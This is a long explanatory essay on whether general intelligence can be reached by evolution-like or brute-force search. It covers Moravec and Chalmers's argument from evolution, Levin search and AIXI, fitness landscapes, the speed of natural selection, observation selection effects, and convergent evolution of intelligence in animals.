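# Can general intelligence be reached by brute-force search, as evolution reached it, or is human thought too special to model?

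## What is the argument from evolution, and what does it have to answer?

The argument from evolution is that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, people can produce it artificially. Supporters expect a long enough search, or a good enough engineer, to produce a machine with human abilities. Opponents hold that human thought has features, such as creativity or dependence on a living body, that prevent any machine from reproducing it, or at least any machine that people would have the resources or knowledge to build.

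Natural selection works without a plan. Organisms differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and organisms whose differences help them survive leave more offspring. Each generation starts from the survivors of the last, and over many generations complicated organs evolve. Evolutionary search is this process of repeated variation and selection, and an evolutionary algorithm (many papers call it a "genetic algorithm") is a computer program that applies it to candidate designs or programs. Brute-force search strictly means testing every candidate, but people also use the phrase loosely for any search that tries candidates without knowing which are promising.

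General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems in nearly all the domains that people can, judged by what a system does. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, the researcher Carl Shulman similarly has in mind systems that can learn almost any task that humans can, including scientific, economic and military tasks. Judging by behaviour leaves aside the objection, made by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, that a program could copy everything a person does and still lack a mind. The philosopher David Chalmers also sets this objection aside in *The Singularity* (2010), a study of whether machines will overtake human intelligence, by stipulating that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He reasons that a machine with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not it was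 conscious.

Building a mind also differs from modelling one. Building a mind means producing a system that does what intelligent beings do, by whatever means. A model of a mind is a description or program that predicts or explains how a mind behaves. An emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave like that brain. Parents create human-level intelligence with no model of it, and a psychologist may have a good model of memory without knowing how to build anything that remembers. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, complain that AI researchers have a history of mistaking their artifacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds. The opposite mistake is to think that people cannot build what they cannot model.

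### From Moravec to Chalmers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford University, made an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). If something has evolved, he wrote, we can be sure that designing something equally good is "not an impossibly difficult task". He reasoned that the same difficulty arises in biology and technology, and that the same method reduces it in both. The number of possibilities to examine when searching for the best assembly of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. Designing in stages, by making small subassemblies and then combining them into larger units, takes far less effort, because the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and roughly in proportion to the number of stages.

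Suppose a device has 20 parts and ten options for each part, which gives 10<sup>20</sup> possible versions. If a designer can settle the parts in four groups of five, each group has 10<sup>5</sup> versions to try, or 400,000 trials in all, plus the work of fitting the groups together. Moravec noted that the result probably uses more parts and runs less efficiently than the best possible design. The reduction in trials also depends on being able to tell a good subassembly from a bad one before the whole exists. Evolution met that condition wherever partly developed organs were already useful to the organisms that had them.

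Moravec's favourite comparison for AI was with flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Early attempts, such as Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft, had engines too weak for their weight. Moravec thought the finer points of lift and turbulence were best tackled after some experience with poor aeroplanes. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He thought AI had the same problem as Langley, with computers between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at the things it does best, such as seeing.

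John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, read a draft of Moravec's paper and doubted its conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called this "simply false", but Moravec kept the sentence in the later version. McCarthy also remarked that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This is a fair warning against copying animal brains merely because animals have them, but it doesn't weaken Moravec's main inference, which is that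 people can design what has already evolved.

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares building AI with building flying machines. In it, an imagined sceptic objects that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so engineers might have to breed their machines in the same way, through generations of crashes. The essay sides with an optimist who forecast flight for the date when engines would match bird muscle in power for their weight, and the historical data support that forecast. But flight is only one case, and it cannot show that crude designs for thinking machines would also start to work once they had enough computing power.

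Moravec came to use evolution as a guide to building intelligence as well as proof that it was possible. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) proposed developing robots in small, commercially useful steps, along a path parallel to the evolution of the vertebrate nervous system. The path "demands no great theories or insights", he wrote, though they could help. He compared the memory of large computers with the size of the largest nervous systems and found that computers had grown about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in each hundred million years, or ten million times as fast. This comparison covers only size, so it is little evidence of what a large memory can do without the right program.

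Chalmers turned the argument into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" in this argument means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "Before long" means within centuries, a much looser deadline than most enthusiasts set. A "defeater" is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers supports the second premise by noting that evolution had no intelligence or forethought. People have both, so in principle they should be able to get the same result much faster.

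Chalmers concedes that an opponent can deny that evolution produced intelligence. An opponent can also grant that it did but argue that people cannot mechanically repeat the process, because it involved help from a superior intelligence, some other non-mechanical process, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To make these disagreements explicit, Chalmers adds to both premises the condition that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept, because people seem able to repeat a process that was mechanical and not wildly lucky. Anyone who believes in divine help, non-mechanical processes or extraordinary luck must now reject the first premise instead, and defend that belief as a claim about the history of life.

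A process can be mechanical and free of miracles and still be too long and tangled for anyone to reproduce. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky pressed this worry, and Chalmers replies in *The Singularity: A Reply* that nobody has to re-create the whole history of life. It is enough to find a process that is relevantly similar in that it yields an intelligent system, and it may do so by quite a different route. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that such a process is within reach. Because of this doubt and the problem of luck, he gives the argument from evolution a secondary role. His main argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave as intelligently as the original.

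### Two versions of the argument

Moravec and Chalmers leave open whether engineers would imitate evolution or merely be encouraged by its success. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate these two possibilities. In their argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success is evidence that the problem cannot be very hard, whatever method engineers use. Their argument from evolutionary algorithms is a plan to run the search again on computers.

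| Step | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same. |
| Inference from the fact | If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution. | The same. |
| Link to machines | If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably do it before too long. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the selection that a non-hard evolutionary process carried out. |
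| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. | Evolutionary algorithms will produce systems with human-level intelligence before long. |

Both versions depend on the word "non-hard", which Shulman and Bostrom explain with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path connects them, so only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life develops human-level intelligence. The scenarios differ in the shape of the fitness landscape, a map of all possible designs in which height represents success. Blind search does well when small steps lead uphill, but almost always fails when the peaks are isolated on a plain. The existence of humans does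 not by itself show which scenario is true, because any creatures who wonder about their origins will find that evolution produced them, however rarely it does so.

The argument from problem difficulty has its own weak point, which is the step from evolution to engineers. A problem that was not hard for natural selection, with its enormous populations and stretches of time, may still be unmanageable for a few thousand researchers. One answer is that human ingenuity makes up the difference, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution, or the argument is circular. Too much optimism about ingenuity also makes evolution irrelevant, because if researchers can solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind search, it does not matter how hard this one was for evolution. The argument is therefore useful only to someone who thinks engineers can match evolution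 but cannot solve problems that are extremely hard for it.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms doesn't rely on human ingenuity, but it requires a great deal of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simply repeating evolution would remain out of reach even after another century of growth in computing power at its historical pace. An engineer who selected directly for intelligence could save a large but unknown part of the work. Because the size of the savings is unknown, they say, a supporter has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty. If intelligence was hard to evolve, even more computing power would be needed, because a reliable search would have to simulate vast numbers of planets to find one where intelligence evolved. Neither version of the argument implies that evolution's method is the only or easiest way to reach intelligence.

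### Why human thought might be special

Several of the objections have nothing to do with evolution's luck or its cost. They concern human thought itself:

- The physicist David Deutsch, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, holds that people alone can create new explanations, and that nobody can program this creativity before understanding it.
- Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that the brain and nervous system form a complex dynamic system of a sort that no mathematical model running in a computer can capture.
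- The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, in their replies to Chalmers, stress what a mind owes to its body and to its culture.
- The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, contends that for any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic there is a truth that it cannot produce and that a human mind can see.
- Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.
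- Van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, offer a proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the cost grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to pay it.
- Dualists of the kind that follows Descartes hold that a non-physical mind acts on the brain, in which case copying the brain might leave out something essential.

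### Possible, affordable, and without understanding

People on both sides often treat three claims as one. The first is that an artificial system could have general intelligence. The second is that building one is feasible with the computing, money and time available to people. The third is that people could build one without a theory of how thought works. Evolution supports the first claim most directly, since it shows that a physical process can produce a thinking thing, provided that the process really was mechanical. It also supports the third, because the process needed no theory. It gives much less support to the second, because evolution had a whole planet and several billion years to work with.

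The objections divide along the same lines. Lucas argues that modelling the mind is impossible, at least for machines as he defines them, which follow definite rules. He grants that a machine could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but denies that a single machine could simulate all of it. Chalmers replies to Lucas and Penrose that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain exploits some process that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might build a device that exploits it too. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues concerns whether the computation required is feasible. The book by Landgrebe and Smith is harder to place, because they call machine intelligence impossible for mathematical reasons, but Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show it to be impossible only in practice, and only with the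 mathematics now in use.

Deutsch accepts that a machine could have general intelligence. He argues from the universality of computation that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical process in as much detail as we like, though this leaves open how much time and memory it would need. But he denies that people can build such a machine without understanding how creativity works, and he expects the breakthrough to come from philosophy. He even thinks that only a single idea may be missing, because the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees are so few. An obvious reply from evolution is that natural selection produced creative people without any theory of creativity. A defender of Deutsch could answer that such a search takes far too much time and memory for people to repeat, and the disagreement would then be about whether people could ever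 have enough of both.

McCarthy and Moravec had already taken opposite sides of that exchange. McCarthy thought that with the right ideas the computers of 1976 might be enough, and that without them a billionfold increase might not be. Moravec expected the ideas to come in large part from cheap computing. Emulation falls somewhere between the two positions. Chalmers suggests that people could first copy a brain physically by brute force and develop a theoretical understanding later, once they had a copy they could easily experiment on. They would still need to know in great detail how neurons work and connect, but not why that arrangement produces thought.

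## Was evolution a brute-force search?

Evolution was a brute-force search in the loose sense that mutations arise without regard to whether they will help. It did not test every candidate, as a strict brute-force search would, because far too few organisms have ever lived. The difference matters for the argument from evolution because a fast enough computer can list and test candidates, but natural selection also relied on features of living things that a computer program may lack.

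### The cost of testing everything

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method for solving problems by trying all possible programs. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter illustrates it in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) with just two programs. Suppose either might solve a problem, and nobody knows which is quicker. Running both at half speed until one finishes takes at most twice as long as running the quicker one alone. Levin's universal search does the same with every possible program. Because there are infinitely many, they can't all get equal shares of the computer's time, so a program *l* bits long gets a fraction 2<sup>−*l*</sup> of it. The computer checks each answer the programs produce and stops when one passes.

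Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the cost of this method:

total time ≤ 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*

Here *l* is the length of a program that solves the problem, and *t* is the time needed to run it and check its answer. Nobody has to know anything about the program in advance except that it exists, but without such knowledge, every extra bit of length doubles the limit.

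A program of 1,000 bits is 125 bytes, about the length of one long sentence. There are 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, strings of that length. If the right one runs in a second, Levin's method guarantees an answer only within about 10<sup>301</sup> seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old. The search would end sooner if a shorter program also solved the problem. Faster hardware makes little difference, because a computer a trillion times as fast could find a program only 40 bits longer in the same time.

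Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, applied exhaustive search to intelligence. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so Hutter designed a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and allows each one *t* steps per decision. It first goes through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward. For each decision, it runs them all and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. The time per decision grows as *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>, and the initial proof checking takes even longer. Hutter thought a direct implementation would be feasible for toy problems at best,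 and he listed genetic algorithms among the ideas that might replace plain enumeration.

Exhaustive search also needs a test of success. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not by itself produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in nature, because those tasks are hard to define precisely. Levin's method works only if the computer can check answers quickly. Evolution tested whether an organism survived and reproduced, which nobody needed to define, although each test could take a lifetime.

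### Too few creatures

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Baum compared the number of organisms with the number of possible genomes. Shulman and Bostrom report his very rough estimate that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have existed on Earth, while Palermo's (2020) review of the book puts the figure at about 10<sup>35</sup>. The human genome has three billion letters, each one of four, so there are 4<sup>3,000,000,000</sup> possible genomes of that length. That is about 10<sup>1.8 billion</sup>, a number with 1.8 billion digits, compared with 41 digits for Baum's highest estimate.

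If every one of 10<sup>40</sup> creatures had tried out a different sequence, they could have covered all the sequences of about 66 letters and no more. Yet no known organism with a DNA genome has fewer than 150,000 letters, according to Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*

Two replies might weaken this argument. First, much of the genome may do nothing. Baum thought that its effective content might be as little as 10 megabytes, as Palermo notes, but 10 megabytes still allow about 10<sup>24 million</sup> possibilities. Second, a search can stop at its first success, and a great many different genomes might build an intelligent creature. Random sampling would then have worked if at least one genome in 10<sup>40</sup> could do so. Baum's conclusion therefore assumes that such genomes are much rarer than that. Nobody has counted them,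 but the assumption is safe, since a random string of DNA letters does not normally build a living thing of any kind.

Shulman and Bostrom add that Baum leaves out other planets. With enough of them, chance alone would produce intelligence somewhere. But 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with 10<sup>40</sup> creatures each would provide only 10<sup>1040</sup> trials, a negligible fraction of 10<sup>24 million</sup>. The genomes of living things also closely resemble those of their relatives, as we would expect if each generation started from the last rather than from an independent random draw.

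### How selection avoids the cost

The biologist Richard Dawkins showed how much this starting point matters with a short program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The target is a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27<sup>28</sup> possible strings, or about 10<sup>40</sup>. This happens to match Baum's highest estimate of the number of creatures. The program begins with a random string and copies it repeatedly with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target, however slightly, and copies that one in turn.

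In the run Dawkins printed, the program reached the target in generation 43, which would be 4,300 strings with a hundred copies in each generation. His first version took half an hour, and a version in a faster programming language took 11 seconds. He calculated that the same computer would need about 10<sup>30</sup> years if each attempt had to produce the whole line at random.

The mathematician Herbert Wilf and the geneticist Warren Ewens worked out the general rule. In the model of Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, someone guesses a word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K*, learns after each round which letters are right, keeps those, and guesses the others again. Without keeping any letters, the guesser needs about *K*<sup>*L*</sup> rounds on average. With keeping, the average is approximately

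(ln *L* + 0.577) / ln(*K*/(*K* − 1)) + ½

which grows only as *K* times the logarithm of *L*. For Dawkins's phrase, the formula gives about 104 rounds.

In an example closer to biology, Wilf and Ewens supposed that 20,000 genes each had to change to a better version, and that each had a 1 in 40 chance of doing so in any round. They got this chance by assuming a population with a million births a year, which would supply about 250 new mutations per gene, and guessing that one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement. Guessing all the genes at once would take 40<sup>20,000</sup> rounds, or about 10<sup>32,000</sup>. Keeping each improvement as it appears cuts this to about 390. Real evolution is much slower, as they partly acknowledge, because a useful mutation takes many generations to spread and often dies out by chance. But no realistic delay of this kind would make the time grow exponentially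 with the number of genes, as it does when they are all guessed at once.

Critics object that the weasel program compares every string with a target phrase, while nature has no finished human to compare apes with. Dawkins himself called the program misleading in this respect. He meant it only to show how selection in many steps differs from selection in one. In *Climbing Mount Improbable* he described programs without a fixed target, in which simulated spider webs evolved because some caught more flies than others. Such programs need only a measure of success, so the programmer does not have to know what the winning web will look like.

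Removing the target leaves in place the weasel program's more serious assumption, that a correct letter always raises a string's score, whatever the other letters are. "METHINKS" with one letter wrong scores nearly as well as the finished word. A real organ with one part missing may be nearly as good as the complete organ, or it may be useless.

### Why the landscape must have structure

In the late 1980s, Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed the *NK* model, which lets biologists vary this assumption. The researcher chooses how much the effect of each letter in the genome depends on the other letters. A population starts with one random genome, mutations appear one at a time, and selection keeps those that raise fitness. Evolution stops at a genome that no single change can improve, the top of a hill in the fitness landscape.

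Peck and Waxman compare the two extremes for a genome of five million letters, the size of a bacterium's. If every letter acts independently, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three quarters of its letters. If every letter affects the value of every other, the expected number of improvements before evolution stops is about ln(3*L* − 1), or 17. The population gets stuck on a local peak near its starting point, with only one letter in 300,000 changed. Mutation and selection work the same way in both cases, and only the landscape differs. Peck and Waxman note that interactions between genes are everywhere in living organisms, so real landscapes are not perfectly smooth. Real landscapes cannot be close to the rugged extreme either, because complicated organs would never have evolved on them.

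David Wolpert and William Macready proved a much more general result in 1997, which they named the No Free Lunch theorem. It applies to searches that go through a finite set of candidates without checking any candidate twice. All search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates. A method that always moves toward higher scores does no better on average than one that always moves toward lower scores or one that picks at random.

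A small example shows why. Suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and each is either good or bad, which makes eight possible landscapes. A searcher tries A and finds that it is good, which leaves four landscapes. B is good in two of those four, and C is also good in two. The success of A therefore gives no reason to try its neighbour B before C. The same reasoning applies to a billion designs. If all landscapes are equally likely, the scores already found carry no information about the rest.

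The theorem does not count against evolution, because the landscapes evolution searches are not a random sample of all those mathematically possible. In nearly all possible landscapes, the height of one point is unrelated to the height of the next. But organisms develop by physical and chemical processes in which a small genetic change often has a small effect, so the offspring of a successful animal are likely to be fairly successful too. Blind search can do well under these conditions, but a search method beats random guessing only where its way of moving from one candidate to the next suits the structure of the landscape.

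The landscape depends on how the genome encodes the organism, so an engineer who wants to copy evolution has to supply a suitable encoding as well as a computer. Ordinary program code is a poor choice, since changing one character at random usually stops the program from working. The parameters of a neural network are better, because changing one of them slightly usually changes the output slightly. The evolution of eyes and livers does not prove that a gentle slope led all the way to human intelligence, since that part of the path could have been improbable even if the rest was easy.

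### How fast selection can gather information

Biologists have also tried to calculate the maximum speed of selection in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes selection as transferring information from the environment into the genome by removing the variants that do badly in that environment. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had shown that the number of deaths needed to establish a new gene variant does not depend on how strongly selection favours it. Motoo Kimura then showed that this number equals the information gained.

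Kimura put the maximum information gain from selection at one bit per generation for a population that doubles and then loses half its members. At that rate, selection is still far more efficient than exhaustive search. A population could gain 1,000 bits in 1,000 generations, while an exhaustive search for 1,000 bits would have to cover about 10<sup>301</sup> candidates. This requires a fitness landscape that lets the population gain the bits one at a time.

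The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex greatly raises the limit. Worden (2022) describes MacKay's model in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* in order to argue against it. Each individual has a genome of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. In a random population the average fitness is *G*/2, and individuals typically differ from it by an amount on the order of √*G*. If the less fit half dies, the average rises by a similar amount. Without sex, the survivors are then too alike for this to continue, and the gain is at most about one bit per generation. Sex restores the variation by recombining the parents' genes, so the population can gain about √*G* bits again. For a genome of 10<sup>8</sup> useful bits, that is 10,000 bits per generation.

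The mathematician John Baez (2017) found in *Information Geometry (Part 16)* that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness. Anything that maintains useful differences between individuals therefore maintains the speed of learning.

Worden had derived a much lower limit in 1995. He argued that if each pair has *N* offspring, a species gains less than about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation, with or without sex. Eight offspring per pair would therefore allow at most about two bits. He counts only information that shows in the body or behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed. MacKay replied that Worden had wrongly treated an individual's chance of having children as fixed by its own genes, when it depends on competition with others. Worden thinks this makes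 little difference, though he concedes his proof was not rigorous.

Worden mainly objects that the effects of genes don't simply add up. The enzymes in a chain of chemical reactions all have to work, so their contributions to fitness must at least be multiplied, and if one is zero, the product is zero. But multiplication alone does not restore the lower limit, because MacKay's model keeps the fitter half of the population, and ranking individuals by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. Stronger interactions, such as genes that help in one combination and harm in another, would slow evolution. These certainly exist, so the true limit for a sexual species probably lies between the two estimates. Selection also has to use much of its power to preserve what has already evolved. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*,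 a forum essay that accepts the one-bit limit, points out that mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in a hundred million, and that selection must keep removing the harmful errors.

Our ancestors' brains grew most during a period of two million years, or about 80,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, to our ancestors' design in that time. Worden concludes that the new design information in the human brain must be very small compared with what was already in the mammalian brain. At MacKay's rate, there would be no practical limit over that period. If Worden is right, the last step to human intelligence was short, but engineers can benefit from this only if they have a substitute for the mammalian brain it started from.

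### Whether evolution improves its own search

The computer scientist Richard Watson (2017), in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, argues that evolution changes both the landscape it searches and its method of search as it proceeds, and so gets better at evolving. His example is an animal's legs. If the front and back legs vary independently, a taller animal needs several separate mutations, and the intermediate forms, with legs of unequal length, may be worse off than their ancestors. If all four legs vary together, a single mutation can produce a taller animal that walks properly. Genes control whether the legs vary together, so past selection can make later improvements easier to reach.

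Watson bases the general claim on computer models of gene networks, in which some genes turn others up or down. Selection changes the strength of these connections in the direction that increases fitness, much as training changes the connections in a neural network in the direction that increases reward. The network then tends, without any foresight, to produce combinations of traits that worked well in the past. As we would expect from the No Free Lunch theorem, this kind of learning can help with a new problem only if the problem resembles old ones. Models also cannot show how much of the speed of real evolution comes from such learning.

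Other features of living things have a similar effect. Bacteria pass genes directly to one another, so a useful gene can move into a lineage that never evolved it. Sexual recombination combines improvements that arose in different individuals. Shulman and Bostrom report that Baum believed the organisation of the genome was a valuable representation for evolutionary search, and that it existed long before nervous systems did. It is therefore risky to start counting evolution's relevant work from the first neurons.

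Evolution was still wasteful in ways an engineer could easily avoid. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it continues to produce mutations that have always been lethal, and that it doesn't use statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations. This is compatible with Watson's claim that evolution became smarter, because a process can improve a great deal and still be inefficient.

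In the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a forum essay by TsviBT (2023) about artificial general intelligence, one reader argued that evolution sets an upper bound on how hard intelligence is to create. The reader reasoned that evolution had overcome every difficult obstacle by "inefficient brute force", so there could be only so many of them. TsviBT agreed that evolution was inefficient but disagreed that it was brute force. TsviBT replied that evolution is brute force only in the sense in which everything is "just physics", because the search also relies on many "design ideas" that the genome and, to some extent, the surrounding ecology already contain.

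The reader's upper bound still holds despite this objection, since evolution did produce intelligence, whatever we call its method. But it is an upper bound on the difficulty for a process that had those design ideas available. TsviBT saw a dilemma in rerunning evolution on a computer. A faithful copy would need a great deal of computing power, and a simplified one might leave out some of the dimensions along which evolution searched. An engineer can probably leave out the evolution of digestion. But fixing the genetic encoding at the start to save time prevents the search from improving it, and Watson's models suggest that such improvements made later steps much easier.

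## Does our having evolved show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

Our own evolution shows that intelligence can evolve, but not that it evolves easily. Even in the Hard Intelligence scenario, where intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets, every evolved civilisation would find that evolution had produced it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only observe from places that produced observers. It casts doubt on a premise of both versions of the argument from evolution, that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution.

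Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. Sonar probably isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. We can't reason the same way about intelligence, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved.

### Two assumptions about observers

Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person sits alone in a numbered room and knows these rules. You discover that your room is one of the first ten, and you have to judge how the coin landed.

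Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly sampled from their reference class, the set of observers they might have turned out to be. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

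Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour possibilities with many observers. Tails would mean 100 times as many people, so before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing your number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

| | Probability of heads before you see the number | Probability of heads once you know you are in rooms 1 to 10 |
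|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| With self-indication added | 1/101 | 1/2 |

In both Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence, every evolved intelligent being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. If those beings are the reference class, our existence gives us no reason under self-sampling to prefer either scenario. Under self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, which would produce about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us. Someone who began undecided should now think it 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence, including evidence from biology, made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a believer in self-indication should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars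 against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

Shulman gives an example where this kind of reasoning seems natural. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is much more likely. People disagree about whether existing is like getting such a call. One difference is that someone whose phone stays silent can infer that heads is more likely, while someone who doesn't exist can't infer anything.

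Many people distrust self-indication because it settles a question about biology using almost no biology. Shulman calls it "almost an a priori argument". It also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. One reader of Shulman and Bostrom blamed this on careless use of infinity, but Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) produce the same difficulty with a finite number in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. Suppose someone proposes that each planet has 10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup> copies of itself on "other planes". A believer in self-indication would find this hard to reject, because the number of observers would outweigh the theory's implausibility.

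Self-indication does not imply that intelligence is as easy to evolve as possible. It favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, which is a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear and no sign of anyone else in the sky. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would see that. Advanced civilisations might also simulate huge numbers of people like us on computers. If they do, a few civilisations could produce about as many such observers as a great many could. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under self-indication, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nowhere near as rare as in Hard Intelligence.

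A reader who accepts self-indication can therefore grant the "non-hard" premise without further evidence. Other readers have to look in the history of life for evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

### Clever animals on other branches

Under self-sampling, we were bound to find that every innovation needed for human intelligence had evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any had evolved twice or in animals outside our ancestry. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, is therefore evidence that the trait is not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach the same result with their statistical model, in which a second independent origin rules out extremely long waiting times.

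Octopuses are the example most distantly related to humans. Our last common ancestor lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Earthworms descend from it too. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and ravens share an ancestor with us from about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

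Before learning about these animals, someone might have suspected that complex learning or tool use was the improbable part of our evolution. Shulman and Bostrom argue that each time we can dismiss such a suspicion, we should become less confident that intelligence was hard to evolve, because that confidence is the sum of our confidence in the particular ways it could have been hard.

Bird intelligence counts as a separate origin only if birds and mammals did not inherit their clever brains from their common ancestor. Biologists argued about this for decades, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Mammals reason with the neocortex, an outer sheet of six layers of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, and early anatomists thought they acted on reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal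 ventricular ridge contains circuits much like those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

In February 2025 the journal *Science* published three studies that bear on the dispute. Fernando García-Moreno and his team recorded when each type of neuron formed in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos, and where it ended up. The animals' circuits looked very similar, but they developed at different times, in different orders and in different brain regions. Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues mapped the cell types in the bird forebrain and compared them with those of lizards and mice. They found similar circuits made of different kinds of neuron. Both results suggest that the circuits evolved independently.

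The third study, by Niklas Kempynck and Nikolai Hecker, shows that the independence was only partial. Using machine learning, they found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that control how these regions develop. The inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other neurons, are also alike in birds and mammals. Similar circuits therefore evolved twice, but from some of the same parts. The evidence also concerns circuits for the senses more directly than those for reasoning. García-Moreno's group refer to "sensory circuits" in the title of their paper, as cited in the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*.

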